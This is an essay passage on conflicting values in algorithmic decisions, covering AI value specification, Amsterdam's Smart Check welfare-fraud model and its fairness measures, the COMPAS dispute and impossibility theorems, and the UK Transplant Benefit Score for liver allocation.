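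The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin denied that values really conflict. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that they support one another when people interpret them properly. On his account, liberty is not the freedom to do whatever one likes, so a fair tax takes away no liberty worth having. Some apparent conflicts do come from crude definitions, but redefining values can also hide losses. If the firm redefined merit to include the diversity of its workforce, choosing between A-plus and B might no longer mean choosing between merit and equality, yet the same people would gain and lose places.

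### Two arguments about AI

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity limits what AI can and should decide. Machine learning needs an *objective function*, a formula that scores a system's performance as a single number, which training then raises or lowers. If Chang is right, some choices have no such number. Goodman directs this partly at the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that machines should learn what people value by watching what they choose. Suppose the directors pick A over B one year and B over A-plus the next. A machine that modeled them with one utility function would infer that A was at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A-plus, even though A-plus is better than A. It would attribute the inconsistency to error, although both choices were permissible.

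Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of a fair algorithm, and several are incompatible with each other in most real cases. Goodman concludes that some of these definitions are on a par, and that only people can commit to one, after which engineers may build it into a system.

The worked example supports Goodman's case against capturing plural values in one utility function, but it does not show that software cannot handle them. A short program could store the whole range of weights, discard A and C, and report that A-plus and B remain. It could also pick one of the two at random. Whether it should do so is a moral question about responsibility, and Goodman's answer rests on his view that making such commitments is central to human agency. Nor does a conflict between definitions of fairness by itself establish that they are on a par. Two fairness measures can be impossible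 to satisfy together even when one is clearly better for the purpose. In screening for a dangerous but treatable disease, for instance, missed cases usually matter more than false alarms.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a broader claim about attempts to align AI with human values by fixing those values in advance, whether as a formula learned from people's ratings or as a list of written principles. One of its three premises is pluralism. The others are that facts about what people choose do not establish what they ought to choose, and that advanced AI changes the world in ways that alter what the values mean. "Consent", for example, becomes less clear when users approve an assistant's actions because the assistant has learned to win their trust.

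Spizzirri considers the obvious technical remedy of keeping several objectives and calculating the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Among the four procedures, that set is A-plus and B. The system still has to choose between them, and Spizzirri argues that it must then use a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale.

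The table shows that keeping objectives separate only postpones the choice. But the three ways of making that choice are less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. Even an arbitrary choice from the frontier could never produce C, and people can settle one policy for thousands of cases instead of deciding each one. Pluralism by itself also doesn't count against a fixed specification. Plural values might never change, in which case a fixed range of weights and a fixed tie-breaking rule would represent them well enough.

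Spizzirri's main conclusion is that the fault lies in *closure*, the point at which a specification stops responding to the activity it governs. This conclusion therefore depends mostly on the premise about change, and it applies most strongly to highly autonomous systems. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, and a program that ranks applicants for a hundred traineeships can be such a tool.

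## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the choice between fairness measures

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing a tool of this limited, closely watched kind, called Smart Check, to pick out applications for social assistance that needed further checks. The officials knew how badly such projects could go. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to profile families claiming childcare benefit and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to send fewer people for needless investigation than its caseworkers did, and to spread its mistakes more fairly.

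### How the city built Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reviews the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the person's home, and payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city intended its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, to eventually take over the caseworker's initial review. Officials projected that it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

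The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, a method that calculates a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. A score above 0.56 flagged an application for investigation, but the model did not decide anyone's benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes tests that Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom,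 designed after obtaining the code from the city. Officials ran those tests on the real data.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it saw only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these examples carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in their ordinary work. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, so the model could copy any prejudice among its staff, as the St George's program did.

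### Four measures of one model

A false positive occurs when the model flags an application that doesn't warrant investigation, and a false negative when it passes one that does. There are several ways to compare these errors between groups, and Lighthouse Reports published four such comparisons for the city's original model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Value behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
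| Share flagged | flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% | No group should attract more suspicion than another |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | A flag should rest on equally good evidence, whoever receives it |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Groups should bear equal burdens of needless investigation |
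| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who did not warrant investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Innocent people should run equal risks |

Whether the model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants, and by how much, depends on the fairness measure. Non-Dutch applicants are 29% worse off by false positive share and 70% worse off by false positive rate. By false discovery rate, Dutch applicants are worse off, because the model is wrong more often when it flags them.

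The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations were harmful, so no group should suffer more of them than another. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it concerned the efficiency of the predictions more than the effect on vulnerable groups. Rejecting it was a little hasty, because a Dutch applicant could fairly object if the city sent investigators to her home on weaker evidence than it required for her neighbour.

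The concern with false positives is easier to defend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, ties the choice of measure to how the decision affects people. Missed cases may matter most when a positive result only triggers a second look, but when it sends someone to jail, the main concern is jailing people who would not have offended. A welfare investigation is formally a second look, but one that includes home visits and checks of bank statements feels more like a penalty.

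The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to follow up the applications that the model flags. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applicants were innocent, which means investigating some of them.

But wrongly flagging the same share of applicants in each group can still leave innocent people in one group more likely to be flagged. Among Dutch applicants, the model wrongly flagged 13.70% of the whole group, which was 25.86% of its innocent members, so about 53% of the group must have been innocent and 47% investigation-worthy. The same calculation puts the investigation-worthy share, or base rate, at about 60% for the non-Dutch group. If the city had also cut the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26%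 for an innocent Dutch applicant.

Base rates this high come from data that over-represents suspect cases. Among ordinary applicants, nearly everyone is innocent, so the false positive share and the false positive rate are almost equal. If the true base rates were 5% and 8%, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of each group, the false positive rates would be 10.5% and 10.9%. In live use, choosing between these two measures therefore mattered much less than rejecting the false discovery rate.

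### The first test, the correction and the pilot

In the first test, the model scored applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

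Unusually, the city had run the same test on its caseworkers. It found roughly the reverse pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This made it hard to say whether the model was fairer than the existing human process, because their errors fell more heavily on different groups. Lighthouse Reports judged that this first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

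The data scientists tried to correct it by reweighting the training data. An example with a weight of two influences training as much as two ordinary examples. Among the investigation-worthy cases, they gave people with a Western nationality more weight and people with a non-Western nationality less. Among the innocent cases, they did the opposite. This weakened the connection between nationality and suspicion in the data, which made features that happened to correlate with nationality less useful for prediction.

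Reweighting seemed to work on the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged about the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But some other gaps got worse. The original model already flagged innocent full-time parents more often than other innocent applicants, and reweighting widened the difference, which the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. A researcher at the national statistics office (CBS) who had worked on fair algorithms in consultation with the city had also concluded, in the office's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their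 promises".

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's register entry. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time its flags had consequences. Bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was meant to reduce the number of people sent for investigation, but it increased that number, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

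The model prompted too many investigations because more than half the cases in its training data were suspect, and Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this. The reversal is harder to explain. The correction suited the old data, but the new applicants may have differed in ways that made it overshoot. Some of the reversal may also be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them all, a 22% gap would mean about 72 men and 88 women were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Accounts conflict on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced them, which left the city with nothing to compare its results with.

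Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another twelve months of testing, but he admitted that the city could not "definitely" say the system did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Elected councillors had played little part until then, having first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work on it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. The pilot also burdened the innocent people it sent to investigators. Stopping it left a moral remainder, because the city still owed them at least an explanation.

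Stopping also meant going back to caseworkers whose own errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said this was also a decision, although it didn't look like one. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, then postponed it several times. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the council from around mid-2024, the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam) conceded that it could not prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. It planned to add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. This is sensible whoever does the screening, because checking only people who seem suspicious never reveals the cases that suspicion missed. Elsewhere in the Netherlands, Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports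 that an internal analysis found the fraud unit of the benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly.

### Why the measures conflict

When reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the mathematical identity behind this result to show that certain measures cannot all be equal across groups.

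Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of investigation-worthy people whom the model flags, so it correctly flags TPR × *p* × *N* people. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. If precision is 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones, and in general

wrong flags = right flags × (1 − precision) / precision

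The false positive rate, FPR, divides the wrong flags by the number of innocent people, which is (1 − *p*) × *N*. Substituting for the right flags, *N* cancels and leaves

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The Amsterdam figures fit. The model correctly flagged 20.88% of all Dutch applicants, which is 44.4% of the 47.0% who were investigation-worthy. For the non-Dutch group, the true positive rate was 59.2%. Putting these numbers and the published false discovery rates into the identity gives

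- Dutch: 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 25.8%
- Non-Dutch: 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 43.9%

Both agree with the published false positive rates, apart from rounding.

The first factor, the odds that a member of the group is investigation-worthy, is 1.67 times as large for the non-Dutch group. If the model had been as precise about Dutch applicants as about non-Dutch ones, and had caught the same share of suspect cases in both groups, the Dutch false positive rate would have been about 26.3%, while the non-Dutch rate would have stayed at 43.9%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in false positive rates in this data, and the city could not change the base rates by adjusting the model. However, the base rates rested on labels that might have been biased.

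If two groups have different base rates, both strictly between 0% and 100%, a yes-or-no classifier cannot have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate in both groups. The only exceptions are classifiers that never flag an innocent person or never flag a guilty one.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores should be *calibrated* within each group, so that about 30% of people given a 30% risk turn out to have the predicted property. People who have the property should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced,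 so it also applies to human judgement, and Amsterdam's caseworkers could not have avoided the trade-off by being more careful unless they made no mistakes at all.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool made by the company Northpointe and used in American courts to score defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high risk. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

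Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The odds of reoffending were therefore 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. If high-risk ratings had been correct equally often for both groups, and the system had flagged the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would still have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS actually flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which widened the gap further.

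*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict between fairness measures to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers who studied educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that several gaps can't all be zero at once, but not that narrowing one must always widen another. Lighthouse Reports makes that stronger claim when it compares the conflict to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

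As a crude counterexample using the city's original figures, suppose officials had randomly discarded one in five flags on non-Dutch applicants. Right and wrong flags would have fallen in proportion, so the gap in false discovery rates would have stayed at 6.3 percentage points. The gap in the share flagged would have fallen from 18.5 points to 7.9, the gap in false positive share from 4.0 to 0.4, and the gap in false positive rate from 18.0 to 9.2. This shows that the trade-off Amsterdam saw after reweighting was specific to that correction, though nobody should adopt this scheme, because it treats people differently by nationality and throws away good evidence. A more accurate model can also narrow several gaps at once, since a perfect one would make no errors.

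Arithmetically, the city could even have equalised three of its four measures. If the model had flagged 36% of each group and been wrong about a third of those it flagged, the share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share would all have matched. The false positive rates would still have differed, at 22.7% for Dutch applicants and 29.8% for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who warranted investigation, the model would have caught 51% of the Dutch but only 40% of the non-Dutch. The constraints are tighter for the scores themselves than for the decision to flag. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one can satisfy any two of these conditions: the same spread of scores in both groups, the same spread among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score in both groups.

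*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that if small differences are tolerated, many models satisfy fairness measures that cannot all be satisfied exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately satisfying all three of their conditions requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect predictions. The two findings are consistent because the tolerance needed depends on how far apart the base rates are and how good the predictions can be.

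Another way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people whose decision to comply with a rule depends partly on the consequences of being caught. An institution could first equalise error rates, then adjust the penalties until both groups comply equally often, which would remove the conflict. But it might have to punish one group more than the other for the same finding. The method also suits welfare poorly, since many faulty applications are honest mistakes that no penalty would deter.

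### Whether fairness requires every measure

The theorem makes some unfairness unavoidable only if fairness requires satisfying all of the conflicting measures. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness doesn't require most of them. He imagined people divided between two rooms, each holding a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It uses the best possible evidence and ignores which room anyone is in, so it doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly.

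Yet the program can fail the usual tests of fairness. Suppose Room A holds ten people with 80% coins and ten with 20% coins, while Room B holds ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. The expected number of heads is ten in each room, so the base rates are equal, and the program predicts heads for ten people in each. On average it will be wrong about two of those ten in Room A and four in Room B. Since ten tails are also expected in each room, the false positive rates are 20% and 40%, and so are the false discovery rates. Some other mixes of coins would also make the share of people predicted to get heads differ between the rooms. Calibration is the only standard measure the program always satisfies, because people it labels 80% always have an 80% chance of heads. Hedden concluded that fairness requires none of the others.

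The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman had already given a reason to resist this argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argued that precision and calibration concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness mainly concerns what to do, and the balance of errors bears on that. A wrong prediction has no consequences for the people holding coins in Hedden's example, but in Amsterdam it might lead to an investigation. The coins also carry true labels, which no welfare office has. Unequal error rates in Amsterdam could come from prejudiced investigators, from features that describe some people's lives badly, or from real differences between groups, and only the last resembles Hedden's example. I think unequal error rates are therefore a reason to look for a cause, not proof of unfairness in themselves.

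Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a model is fair. Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem is that if the data on two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy every measure on any finite list and still differ between the groups on some other measure. De Zwart's worry about migrant women in particular postcodes has the same form. But Matsui Smola and Smola count every statistical difference between groups as unfair, and Hedden's example gives good reason to doubt that.

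Neither argument determines what a city should equalise. Penn and Patty observe that the statistical measures do not specify whose errors matter or how much harm a mistake does. They compare the question of what to equalise to asking a statistician which of the two types of error is worse. Amsterdam's officials were right to base their answer on how investigations affected people.

### Whether the checks should happen at all

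The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, questioned whether the city should use Smart Check at all. City staff first presented the model to the council in autumn 2021. They reduced the number of variables and dropped age in response to its comments, but the council still objected after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said everyone was against it. On its web page about citizen participation, at Open Research Amsterdam, the city credits the council with "valuable input" on Smart Check but doesn't mention its call to stop.

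De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. The officials' stronger argument was that investigations would happen with or without an algorithm, and a more accurate model would subject fewer innocent people to them. The city listed this in the register entry as a gain in proportionality. As a rough estimate, if caseworkers flag 70 people in every 1,000 and more than half of those have done nothing wrong, at least 35 innocent people are investigated, and a model that halved that number would help applicants more than a letter of protest would.

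The officials compared Smart Check with the city's existing checks, while the council compared it with a welfare office that trusted people more. Van der Vliet readily agreed that the existing system discriminated too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the constant demand for paperwork. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied.

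None of the four measures can capture this disagreement, because each one compares groups. A model that wrongly flags 1% of every group and a model that wrongly flags 10% of every group both have a gap of zero. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited the home of every applicant, so the share flagged and the false positive rate were both 100% for every group. The council would probably not have called this fair, even though it was perfectly equal on both measures. A count of needless investigations would better reflect its complaint, and the city should have published one. But the count would not settle whether a problem affecting 3% of applications justifies scoring everybody, or whether a government may judge people by the past behaviour of others who resemble them on paper. Amnesty International thinks it may not. It wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and wants public bodies to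 stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026).

Recent evidence suggests that others share the council's distrust. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first American study, participants chose between a public servant and an AI program that would decide benefit claims one to six weeks sooner but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more of them. On average, people accepted 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a British study, the difference was 5.7 points. In another American study, where people chose between AI programs, claimants cared about accuracy nearly as much as non-claimants did but gave speed only about half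 as much weight.

In the British study, people who do not claim benefits also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. Claimants' guesses about everyone else were not significantly wrong. Having claimed benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, did not reliably improve people's guesses. Telling participants that wrongly rejected claimants could appeal made no significant difference to their preferences. Even when the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, people slightly preferred the public servant.

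These differences are modest, and they come from hypothetical choices about deciding claims in two countries other than the Netherlands. They don't show that recipients reject every use of AI. But they are evidence against attributing the council's opposition to emotion, and they suggest that officials who have never lived on benefits should not rely on their own sense of what recipients would accept.

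## The UK liver-matching score and the weighing of lives, years and waiting

Amsterdam's officials could stop their pilot or could have investigated fewer people, but doctors who allocate donated livers have to choose between patients, since a liver that goes to one does not go to the others. NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, reported in its announcement *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants* that 584 adults were on the UK's active waiting list at the end of March 2025. Since 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) has ranked most adults on the list whenever a suitable liver becomes available.

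### What the score predicts

Before 2018, the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver, and its doctors usually gave it to their sickest suitable patient. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers to named patients across the country. Its web page on the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, gives the aims as more life-years from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

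For each liver and each eligible patient, statistical models predict how long the patient would live with that liver and how long without any transplant. Both predictions cover only the next five years, and the score is the difference:

TBS = predicted days alive with this liver − predicted days alive without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, shows this as the area between two survival curves. A survival curve shows the chance that a patient is still alive at each future date, and the area under it is the expected time alive. Because the curves stop at five years, nobody can score more than about 1,826, the number of days in that period. If the models predict that a patient will live for 1,500 of those days with the liver and 400 without it, the patient scores 1,100.

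NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. The patient facts include age, type of liver disease, several blood results and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. The original models were fitted to data on adults who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated them in 2022.

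The score ranks only some patients. Patients in immediate danger come first, followed by several small groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer. The computer then ranks the remaining adults by TBS, within limits on blood group and body weight. At this stage, it also randomly sends one liver in ten to a separate list of people who need a transplant for unusual reasons, such as unbearable itching. That list is ranked by waiting time. NHSBT sets the share of livers to match the proportion of new patients who have these conditions, and it was 3% at the launch. Most livers from donors whose hearts had stopped are outside the scheme and go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient itself.

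### How the target was chosen

In 2013 NHSBT's liver advisers set up a working group to find the allocation system that would give the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. By choosing these aims, the advisers settled much of the value question in advance, because neither shorter waits nor better quality of life would count in a system's favour. Statisticians then simulated how four allocation rules would have worked in 2013, when there were 1,287 new patients and 629 donors.

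| Rule | Who gets the liver | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | Usually the local centre's sickest patient | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | The patient likely to die soonest without it | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | The patient likely to live longest with it | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | The patient with the largest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

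The utility rule did badly even at producing years of life, probably because patients who would do well after a transplant are often the ones who could have waited for it. The benefit rule did best, but only slightly better than the need rule. It saved no more lives, and its extra 75 patient-years come to about three weeks for each person on the list. The need rule achieved 606 of the 681 patient-years that the benefit rule gained over existing practice, so most of the improvement came from ranking patients nationally by predicted survival rather than from preferring benefit to need. The simulated need rule was also moderate, since it passed over patients with less than an even chance of living five years after the operation.

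The advisers approved the benefit rule in 2015, after scrutiny that included patient groups. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplantation did not worsen. Later results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients who joined the list in the three years before the scheme died or became too ill within a year. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic closed transplant centres for part of this period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effects from the score's.

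### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 researchers calculated the scores the models would give patients at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, using the records of 1,808 people and simulated data. The median predictions, in days, were as follows:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 | 598 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 | 26 |
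| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 | 611 |

(The medians in the last row differ slightly from what subtraction gives, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians.)

The older group's benefit is nearly double the younger group's, although both groups had a median score of 56 on UKELD, the usual British measure of the severity of liver disease. Some older patients could expect a liver offer with a UKELD below 49, the normal minimum for joining the transplant list, while many younger patients needed a score above 60.

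Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 1,600 days for everyone, so ranking patients by benefit is close to ranking them by need. This would also explain why the two rules tied on deaths in the simulation.

The predictions with a transplant are so similar because of the five-year limit. Five invented patients show its effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose doctors know exactly how long each would live.

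| Patient's age | Years left without a transplant | Years left with one | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime | Time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.5 | 11 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 2 months |
| 58 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1 month |
| 52 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 | 3 years |
| 41 | 2.5 | 30 | 2.5 | 27.5 | 10 months |
| 24 | 3 | 22 | 2 | 19 | 8 months |

The 66-year-old comes first under the five-year limit, although the 41-year-old would gain more than twice as many years in all. The calculation counts two and a half years of the 41-year-old's gain and leaves out the other 25. Doubling the window to ten years would not change the order, since the calculation would then count 9.5 years for the 66-year-old and 7.5 for the 41-year-old. The younger patient comes first only if the window is longer than 13 years.

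The score leaves out most of the years that a young patient stands to gain, which is a technical fault because NHSBT says it wants more life-years. The designers left those years out because they lacked long-term data. Longer predictions would also be less certain, but leaving out the later years amounts to giving them no value.

Another technical question is whether younger patients really survive so much longer without a transplant. They may, since young bodies often withstand illness better. But patients leave the waiting list when they get a liver, often because they are getting worse, so researchers cannot tell from the records how long they would have lived without one. The researchers who examined the scores warned of such biases. Better statistics could reduce both problems without anyone changing their values.

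Fixing them would not end the argument. With a window of thirty years, the liver goes to the 41-year-old, who could have waited more than two years, and the 66-year-old dies within six months unless another liver arrives in time. NHSBT's two aims, saving life-years and preventing deaths on the list, were compatible in the simulation partly because the window was short. With a long window they conflict, and the advisers would have to decide how many deaths on the list they would accept for a given number of later life-years. The present ranking also helped older patients, since death rates on the waiting list became equal across the age range after the scheme began, and a correction might undo that.

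### Five claims on one liver

Each patient in the table has a serious claim. NHSBT's aim of gaining the most life-years favours the 41-year-old if those years are counted over a whole lifetime. Under this aim, a year counts equally whoever lives it, and following it avoids giving a scarce organ to someone who would gain little from it.

The principle of rescuing the sickest favours the 58-year-old, who has about five weeks left to live. Most British centres still follow it when allocating livers that the score does not cover, and the American liver system uses it nationally. Its defenders say that a patient who can wait may get another chance at a transplant, but one who is about to die will not. In this case, following the principle means that the liver adds 2.9 years of life instead of 27.5.

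Giving everyone a fair span of life is a different goal from gaining the greatest number of years. The philosopher John Harris discussed it in *The Value of Life* (1985) as the "fair innings" argument, that everyone should have the chance to live to a normal age before others get extra time. On this view the 24-year-old comes first, because without a transplant she would die at 27, while the 41-year-old would reach 43. That difference matters more than the 41-year-old's larger gain from a transplant. An older patient can reply that he wants to go on living as much as anyone does, and that nobody should lose a claim to treatment because of their age.

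Equal waiting favours the 52-year-old, who has been on the list for three years. NHSBT already accepts this principle for the one liver in ten that goes to people with unusual conditions. A queue is easy to understand and treats everyone alike, but it doesn't account for the people who will die before they reach the front.

Patient charities argue most strongly for counting quality of life. Suppose that the 52-year-old has an itch so severe that she can't sleep or work. Her TBS benefit would be zero, because she would survive the next five years with or without a transplant. Health economists sometimes use quality-adjusted life-years, which multiply each year of life by a number from 0 for death to 1 for full health. If her quality of life is rated 0.3 now and would be 0.8 after a transplant, her five-year gain becomes 5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2.5 instead of zero. Counting her suffering this way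 requires someone to decide that a year of her present life is worth 0.3 of a year in full health.

### The charities' case and the review

Seven patient organisations put several of these claims to NHSBT in April 2025, during its review of the scheme. In their joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they accepted that fewer people have died while waiting and that NHSBT never set out to make waiting times equal. They asked NHSBT to give more weight to the years a patient could gain beyond the first five, review how the score uses age, include quality of life, and publish the calculation in a form patients can follow. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Others described losing their jobs or having suicidal thoughts.

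The charities chose these patients' testimonies because they support the case, and patients who died on the list cannot submit any. The testimonies are still good evidence that the working group's brief left out something that matters and that counting deaths or years could not have revealed.

British Liver Trust, another charity, explained that NHSBT's medical director and senior managers would receive the review's recommendations. A draft was ready by September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from the charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties, describes its main proposals:

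- a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical facts as well as UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- standard extra points for patients whose condition the score underrates, in place of separate lists
- an appeals process, and a tool with which people could calculate scores for themselves

Basing the score on need, as proposed, would change its target. This might do little harm, since allocating by need and allocating by benefit led to the same number of deaths and nearly the same number of patient-years in the earlier simulation. But that simulation measured need by the risk of death, which the draft concludes does not capture need. The draft also acknowledges that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting. Removing age from the score could have mixed effects too. If older patients do die sooner than younger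 ones at the same UKELD, a score that ignored age would understate their need.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), its statisticians were still working out in November 2025 what effects the recommendations would have. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the researchers who had criticised the score's treatment of age, would lead its implementation. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks patients by the TBS, with age among its inputs.

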